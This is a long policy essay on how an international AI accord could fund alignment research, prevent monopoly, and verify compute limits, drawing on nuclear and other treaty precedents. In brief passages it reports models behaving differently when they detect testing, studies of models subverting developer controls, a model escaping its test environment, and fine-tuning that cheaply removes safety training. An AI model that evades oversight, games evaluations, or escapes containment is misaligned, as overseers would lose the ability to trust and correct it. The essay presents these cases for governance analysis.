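Another option is to pay researchers directly, as the International Science and Technology Center did, instead of leaving companies in control of the money. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the center in 1992, fearing that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. It opened in Moscow in 1994 and spent more than $800 million over the next two decades on civilian projects that employed tens of thousands of people. Scientists proposed the projects, the donors chose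 among them, and the center paid the participants directly.

In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider it. This is encouraging, but the survey measured intentions, and the scientists who won grants may already have differed from the rest. Many grant recipients also kept their jobs at weapons institutes, and the donors did not control what they did with the rest of their time. An AI fund would have a similar weakness, since a company could cut its own alignment budget as outside money arrived. The center also depended on political goodwill, and Russia left it in 2015.

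Paying for results avoids the need to classify spending. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidize a vaccine against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, and manufacturers earned the subsidy only on doses they supplied. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine. An AI fund could similarly pay for a monitoring system that catches a fixed share of planted sabotage.

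The vaccine's sponsors knew how to tell whether it worked, but tests of alignment are less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes how the testing organization Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Payment for results therefore suits well-defined engineering problems better than the study of how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Such payment also comes late, so researchers without savings or investors need grants as well.

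### Proof of safety as a condition

An accord could require alignment research indirectly, by forbidding developers to train or release a powerful model until they had shown that it was safe. Developers would then have to do whatever research that took. Engineers call such a demonstration a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risk was too high.

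Such a condition gives companies a commercial reason to do alignment research. If a company expects a new model to earn $500 million a month, research that wins approval two months earlier is worth $1 billion to it. But this rewards research for winning approval, which ensures safety only if the test is good. A company could win approval by training a model on problems that resemble the test, without making the model any safer. Companies would also want to keep their methods secret, so several might pay to solve the same problem.

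The larger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to prove a highly capable model is safe. A strict standard would therefore amount to a ban on such models, and companies could meet a lenient one with little new research. The 2026 Singapore agenda calls AI auditing "developing but still immature".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Examiners would therefore need access inside the company throughout development.

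### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models. According to Huamani and Chan, the plan included offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could help police a research quota, because they could ask the people working on a project what it was for.

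The first team came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrival on October 15 and specified that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

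In an assessment published in November and based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. As a result, outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's estimate.

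OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The research group Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which examines the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

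*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's program for embedding evaluators but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

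Other critics doubt that evaluators can be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that METR has a small staff and has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself.

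An accord could fix the problem of revocable access by making access a legal duty. Illinois has taken a step in that direction. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from 2028 a state law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. But a legal right to access would not increase the number of people who understand frontier models. That group is small, and many of its members have worked together or hope to.

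### A joint laboratory

States could also do the research themselves. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modeled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. It would have its own engineers and a lot of compute, and would study frontier models under agreements with the companies that built them. A project that also built frontier models would raise the question of monopoly.

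Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members now contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year together, in proportion to national income, so no state can avoid paying while it remains a member. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. In 2012 its researchers discovered the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted almost half a century earlier.

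Large joint projects can also go badly. ITER, a fusion reactor that rival powers are building together in France, is nine years behind schedule, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). CERN worked with Soviet and then Russian scientists for decades, but ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

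Unlike the particles that physicists study at CERN, the models that alignment researchers most need to study belong to companies, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI's research budget in 2024 was also roughly three times CERN's entire budget, so a laboratory of CERN's size might struggle to attract leading researchers or keep up with the frontier. Even if an accord required companies to share models with the laboratory, a company could comply by lending it one that was a year out of date.

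*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warns that a joint laboratory could spread technology with dangerous uses, and that companies might cut their own safety research because someone else was doing it. The paper recommends strict security, limits on membership, and joint appointments for safety researchers from the leading companies.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) suggests a cheaper way to give outsiders a model to study. Each developer would train and publish a small model that imitates its frontier model. The paper estimates that this would take only one extra training run. The proposal's value depends on whether findings about the small model hold for the frontier model, which is doubtful for dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

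### Pooled testing by safety institutes

Several governments already have institutes that test frontier models. Britain created the first in 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. In May 2024 governments agreed to link these institutes in an international network (*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Bucknall and colleagues report that the network ran a trial exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore, and that the American and British institutes tested models together.

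Pooling tests saves money because countries can share software and divide up the work. It also lets a country without an AI industry learn about systems that its citizens use. If institutes in different countries get the same result, no single government can easily suppress or exaggerate it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside testers often get limited access to models, little information and not enough time. Submitting models for testing is also voluntary in Britain. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British institute, although it promised another organization "wide-ranging access". An accord could require developers to submit every model above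 a threshold to the whole network, but governments might resist letting foreign institutes examine their most valuable technology.

### When alignment research makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. Requiring companies to do more of this kind of research, and to share it, could speed up the AI race that an accord is meant to slow.

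Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of rivals working together on AI safety. The research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help one side catch up with the other. It may expose secrets, such as weak points in a country's computer networks. And a partner could sabotage shared tools by adding a hidden way to control them.

These risks vary with the research topic. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can most easily cooperate on methods for verifying claims about AI and on common procedures, including incident-reporting standards. For example, a method that proves how much compute a training run used does little to improve the model. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support international work on such tools.

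An accord could start by having countries share incident reports, once they had agreed on what counts as an incident. A company can warn other developers that a model escaped its test environment without explaining how it trained the model. Countries could share test procedures next and alignment methods last, after experts had judged how much each method would improve capabilities. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous information, so countries might share the procedure and the scores but keep the questions secret.

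Waiting to share methods is also risky, because a rival's unsafe AI could harm everyone. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from making Soviet weapons less likely to go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets. Countries would find it much harder to share an alignment method that greatly improved a model's abilities.

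Researchers have agreed on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. The 2026 edition added preparing society for failures. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They compare safety research to the aviation safety information shared by competitors Boeing and Airbus. But the agenda doesn't commit anyone to pay for the research. The contributors also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so an accord may need to require companies to apply those methods as well as do new research.

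The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can turn scientific findings into duties. Its parties must reassess their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, with advice from panels of experts on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology. The treaty doesn't pay most of these experts, and its trust fund of roughly $5 million a year covers the secretariat, meetings, and some travel. The parties repeatedly tightened the limits as evidence accumulated and substitutes appeared, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals they control. A two-thirds vote is enough to bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds every party.

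An AI panel could similarly update the list of research that counts toward a quota, or the evidence that a safety case must contain. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, but no treaty uses its findings to update such requirements. A four-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. The ozone panels could see whether the treaty was working by measuring chlorine in the atmosphere, but alignment researchers have no comparable measurement.

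## How an accord could prevent a monopoly of advanced AI

An accord could slow AI development and pay for alignment research, yet still leave one company or country in control of advanced AI. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Some proposals would therefore hand it to an international body. The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

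### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as a report by consultants under David Lilienthal, a public official. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their leading technical mind. In March 1946 they concluded that inspectors alone could not stop states from building bombs. Uranium mines and reactors serve both peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to guess the owners' intentions. The consultants proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have theirs.

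Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. The authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge. Baruch added that violators should be punished swiftly, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

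Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Each plan required the other side to go first. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb program while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building any. The dispute over the veto was just as hard to settle. The Soviet Union could use a veto to block punishment for its own violations, but without one it would be subject to the decisions of a United Nations in which the United States and its friends had a reliable majority.

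At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections and agreed that the ban and the controls could start together, but it never accepted international ownership. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the United States had about 170.

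Better terms might also have failed. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. He had good reason to expect that he could soon end the monopoly himself, and a rival in that position gains little from an offer to share it. American terms and conduct may still have hurt the talks. Dean Acheson, who had supervised the original report, thought that the clause on punishment would wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance and add little, because a great power caught cheating would not submit to a vote. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, in the middle of the talks.

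### India's case against a two-class treaty

The Baruch Plan would have left no country with atomic weapons of its own, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs. India refused to join. In 1965, India and seven other nonaligned countries had sponsored a UN resolution asking for a treaty with an "acceptable balance" of obligations between states with the bomb and states without it. India argued that the finished treaty lacked this balance because its limits and inspections applied only to countries without the bomb. V. C. Trivedi, India's negotiator, compared such controls to locking up law-abiding citizens while lawbreakers walked free.

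The cutoff date made matters worse for India because it permanently kept India out of a group of recognized nuclear powers that included China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

Defenders of the treaty reply that it did not create the inequality, since five countries already had the bomb. They add that a ban on new nuclear powers mainly protects countries without the bomb, which would otherwise have to worry about their neighbors. Nearly every country has accepted this reasoning, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened it in 2008 by exempting India from its rule against selling nuclear technology to countries that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India had to open only its civilian plants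 to inspectors, so it could keep its weapons and still obtain much of what the treaty promises to countries without them.

An AI accord could easily repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's mistake. Under the MIRI draft, the owners of existing models above the training limit, nearly all American or Chinese, would keep what nobody else could legally build. Negotiators could answer India's complaint by setting an end date for this privilege, which the treaty never did for nuclear weapons.

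Six mechanisms appear in the modern debate, and critics have accused nearly all of them of creating or protecting a monopoly.

| Mechanism | Monopoly it could weaken | Monopoly it could create or protect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier agreement on chips | One state's | A cartel of the states that make chips |
| Sharing AI's benefits | One state's | A state that can cut off everyone else |
| Competition law | One company's | A group of leading companies, if they get an exemption |
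| Windfall commitments | One company's wealth | A company whose payments governments depend on |
| Open model weights | A company's or a state's | The few that can afford to train models |
| A single international project | A company's and a state's | The project itself |

### A state monopoly and the supply of chips

The United States already has a large lead in compute. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, in which the country had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's clusters of AI chips, and China about 15 percent. An earlier count found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centers with such chips. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points. If countries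 were companies, the United States and China alone would bring the total to

75² + 15² = 5,850

These figures predate the data centers built in 2026, so the shares may have shifted. Chip production is even more concentrated. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips.

To stay ahead, the United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026, the best chip that China could buy, with a license, was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Liu (2026) reported in June, in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that Washington had also barred Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from freely buying better chips. But Chinese companies could still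 rent them in other countries' data centers.

A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license.

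The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's upper limit, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute for a medium-sized training run without triggering this rule.

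The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The government sees a higher risk of diversion there, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion, so a Malaysian company may need a US license for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. The rule therefore favors American companies in other countries' markets, whatever its effect on smuggling.

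### From export controls to a supplier agreement

Export controls require no restraint from the country that imposes them. An accord could use these controls differently, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for reactors. The few countries that dominate the chip supply would agree to sell to any state that accepts safeguards on its data centers, and to refuse the rest. Such an agreement would need only a handful of founding members because so few countries make the essential parts.

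The United States nearly imposed something similar on its own. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let close allies buy AI chips freely, barred sales to adversaries, and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 H100s each over about three years, with higher limits for those that accepted American conditions. Companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes most of it.

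Amodei proposes that democracies form a voluntary coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, coordinate their safety rules and spread AI's economic benefits, while denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit any country that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

Amodei's proposed supplier agreement could amount to a cartel. Developing countries have long accused the nuclear suppliers of running one. Those suppliers met in secret at first and wrote rules for buyers who had no vote. Amodei can reply that his coalition would be open to newcomers, but its founders would write the standards and could change them whenever an applicant came close to meeting them. Published criteria would help, as would a duty to sell to any country that an independent inspectorate had cleared.

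China is a harder case. Amodei's coalition is meant to keep democracies ahead, so it gives China little reason to accept limits. China could also make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by AsiaOne, sees few Chinese orders for the H200 while China tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China catches up, it could sell chips to countries the coalition had refused, and the suppliers would lose their leverage. A supplier agreement that included China would last longer, but the United States would have to give up an advantage its current policy is meant to protect.

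### Sharing the benefits of AI

Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an AI accord could exchange technology for restraint. Countries that agreed not to build frontier models could receive money, chips, access to other countries' models, or copies of those models. Some of these benefits are easier to take back than others. A company can cut off a foreign customer in minutes, but nobody can recall a copied model. The benefits that are hardest to take back are also the most useful to a country that wants to break the accord, as reactors were under Atoms for Peace.

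Access to a model is the safest benefit for an accord to offer, but also the one recipients can most easily lose. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (Riehl, 2026) describes a surge of interest in Cohere, a Canadian developer that presents itself as a sovereign alternative to American providers. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued that week in Fortune (2026) that "a monopoly of intelligence is inherently brittle." Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, but the episode supports it.

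A small calculation shows how much the risk of a cutoff matters. Suppose foreign models are worth $10 billion a year to a country, and a cutoff would cost it $30 billion because its hospitals and banks had come to depend on them. A weaker domestic model would bring a net gain of $2 billion. If q is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, relying on foreign models is worth

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

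billion dollars. That is more than $2 billion only if q is below 20 percent. Above that, the country does better with its own model, even though it is worse and the country could have been content with restraint.

Some countries wanted their own uranium enrichment plants because they feared that suppliers would cut off their reactor fuel for political reasons. In 2019 the IAEA stocked a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member in good standing can buy if its normal supply fails. An AI accord could create a similar reserve of compute in several neutral countries, with copies of approved models. Host countries would have to promise not to interfere with the reserve, and model developers would have to trust the hosts' security.

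Countries can also pool their resources. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada and Germany launched a technology alliance early in the year, and that Cohere then agreed to buy the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal valuing the combined business at around $20 billion. China has proposed its own international AI organization, which could compete with Amodei's coalition for members. If countries had more suppliers to choose from, being cut off by one would be less dangerous.

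### A company monopoly and the antitrust dispute

Competition law is the usual protection against a monopoly by a company, but it also restricts what competitors may agree on, even for the sake of safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some conversations between companies about safety would need a narrow waiver from this law.

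Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

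Gomez made the broader case against a waiver in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies writing them for the world and deciding how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel. According to Huamani and Chan, he also objected that these companies are all based in one country.

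Gomez's main historical example is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 American regulators gave three rating companies official status and never published criteria for others to earn it. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. This is a good argument against a closed list of approved evaluators, but it is less relevant to a speed limit, because rating agencies never had one.

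A closer parallel to the present dispute dates from 1969, when the US Justice Department accused the American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, they claimed to be working together on a public danger while using the agreement to avoid fixing it.

Officials and others have also criticized the proposed antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion, and he saw the regulations as barriers to new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI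 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

One reply from defenders of cooperation is that technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel. Hoffman (2026) argues this in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* and adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) confirms that Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. But rivalry strong enough to break up a cartel would also break up a voluntary slowdown.

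Another reply is that much cooperation is already legal. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Mercatus Center, which favors free markets, would ask whether a collaboration is likely to reduce consumer welfare, such as by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that standard, companies could share incident reports and methods for testing models. A joint limit on the pace of development would probably fail, because its purpose is to slow innovation. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defense from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work.

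Companies do not need to agree among themselves if a government sets the limit. That would meet much of Gomez's objection, since officials who answer to voters would write the rule and it would apply to everyone. An accord would extend the rule beyond one country. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that governments and civil society take part in the standards body that AI executives proposed to the G7 in June, and that its standards be enforceable.

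Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would remain. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take up 0.4 percent of a $5 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. The rules could exempt small developers, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold, or charge fees in proportion to revenue. A speed limit, by contrast, could favor competitors that are behind, as Amodei's waiting period would if it covered only models more capable than any before them.

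### Sharing a windfall

AI companies could also commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020 with their "windfall clause". The clause would measure profits as a share of the world's total output, so that ordinary success would not trigger it.

Suppose a company promises to pay out 20 percent of any annual profits above 1 percent of world output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the payments would start once profits passed $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe 20 percent of $800 billion, or $160 billion, which is about $20 for each person on Earth. If the company thinks it has a 1 percent chance of earning that much in a given year, the promise has an expected cost of $1.6 billion for that year. The promise is much cheaper to make before anyone knows which company will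 win.

The same delay makes the promise easy to break. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, leaving the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. A treaty could hold companies to such a promise, but governments may later change the treaty's terms. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention would have made seabed mining companies share technology as well as revenue with poorer countries. The United States and other industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement dropped the requirement to share technology before the convention took effect.

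Even under a binding clause, the company would share only the money and would still decide who could use its models and for what. Governments might also come to depend on the payments. In 2003 dozens of American states asked a court to reduce the bond that Philip Morris had to post to appeal a $10 billion verdict. They feared that the full amount would bankrupt the company, which was paying them billions under an earlier tobacco settlement. A government that received a large share of its budget from an AI company would have a similar reason to protect that company.

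### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, making the model open-weight, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it without the developer's permission. In July 2026, the largest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, supporting open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because their wider use increases demand for chips.

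Open weights directly address the problem of revocable access. They also make AI easier to misuse, because users can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, nonetheless argues that restricting open weights would make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train frontier models, so without open weights they must depend on foreign providers or find informal ways around the restrictions. Their use of AI then moves to places nobody monitors.

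Gomes supports this with evidence of evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools they had banned. These cases show that people evade controls on chips and office software, but not that restrictions on weights would cause more harm than they prevented. Establishing that would require comparing misuse with and without the restrictions.

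Gomes also argues that restrictions don't address the real weakness. Researchers removed the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, using a service that OpenAI offered. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't by itself make it safe. But a company that hosts a model can watch for such attacks, block the customer and repair the service, which it can no longer do once it has published the weights. This difference matters most for an accord, because a government cannot pause a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

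Open weights offer limited protection against a monopoly because they spread the ability to use models much further than the ability to make them. The largest models also need many chips to run, and a developer can stop publishing new weights at any time, leaving everyone else with a model that falls further behind each month. Still, a good free model limits what a dominant company can charge and gives countries an alternative if a supplier cuts them off.

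One compromise is to allow open weights for models that pass tests for dangerous capabilities and restrict the rest. That would spread most of the economic benefit, but it would leave the most powerful models, the ones that make a monopoly dangerous, in a few hands. Gomes would leave weights open and put the controls in the chips, which would report their workloads to an international body. Whoever designed those chips would have power over every user, and most of the designers today are American.

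### A single international project

The remaining option is to let one international project build the most advanced AI and forbid everyone else to do so. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would end the race because it would have no competitors. It would also simplify inspection, which Lilienthal's consultants saw as an advantage of international ownership. Any large training run outside the project would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

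This is openly a monopoly, so its defenders must show that nobody could capture it. Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is an encouraging precedent in some ways. Although the United States had the technology and started with 61 percent of the shares, it agreed to a permanent treaty, in force from 1973, that capped any member's vote at 40 percent. But members also had to avoid doing significant economic harm to Intelsat with rival systems, and by 1984 the United States itself wanted to let private competitors in. A satellite network also never offered its owner the military dominance that people expect from superintelligence.

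Voting rules would determine who controlled the project. Suppose the United States and China each have 35 votes, the other members share 30, and decisions require 67. Either superpower could block any decision, because everyone else would have only 65 votes. Together the two would have 70, enough to decide everything without the others, which would make the project a joint monopoly. Requiring 75 votes would force them to win over some of the other members, but each superpower would still have a veto, including over any penalty for its own violations. Baruch and Gromyko fought over this kind of veto, and no voting formula avoids the problem, because a great power that the others can outvote may leave.

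The project's director or a host country's security agency might also take control of the AI and use it against the members. To prevent this, the project could split the key that unlocks the weights among several governments, so that no one could run the model without the consent of, for example, five out of seven. It could also build data centers in several countries, as Lilienthal's consultants wanted to do with nuclear plants. Spreading out the data centers would protect the members less than spreading out the plants would have in 1946, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants would have gained only the uranium or plutonium there. With the key and a copy of the weights from a single data center, a government would have everything the project had built.

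## How compliance would be checked

Under either a cap on training or an international project with a monopoly on frontier AI, each party would want to know that nobody else was secretly training a forbidden model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research lists three useful things to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI can do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four checks. Owners of large clusters of chips would first declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large clusters were missing from the declarations. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check.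 For example, if inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in declared data centers but only 20 percent in hidden ones, it would build a hidden one.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images and site inspections would support them.

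| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip, and where it is | What the chip computes; unregistered chips | Needs some engineering | Size and location of data centers |
| Satellites and power data | Large buildings, heat, electricity use | Purpose of the building; small or disguised sites | Ready for rough detection | Few |
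| Site inspections | Number of chips, wiring, signs of tampering | What the chips compute; other sites | Ready | Layout and equipment |
| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic or power use | Small amounts of undeclared work | Pilot projects | Models and code, if a device leaks |
| Features inside chips | The computation itself | Chips without the features | Years of development | Models and code, if the features fail |
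| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Plans and hidden projects | Small, loyal groups | Ready, but of uncertain reliability | Whatever the staff know |

### The scale of a training run

Verification starts with chips because large training runs need so many of them. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that in training, completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations each second. For a run at the MIRI draft's upper limit, it would need

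10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 79 years

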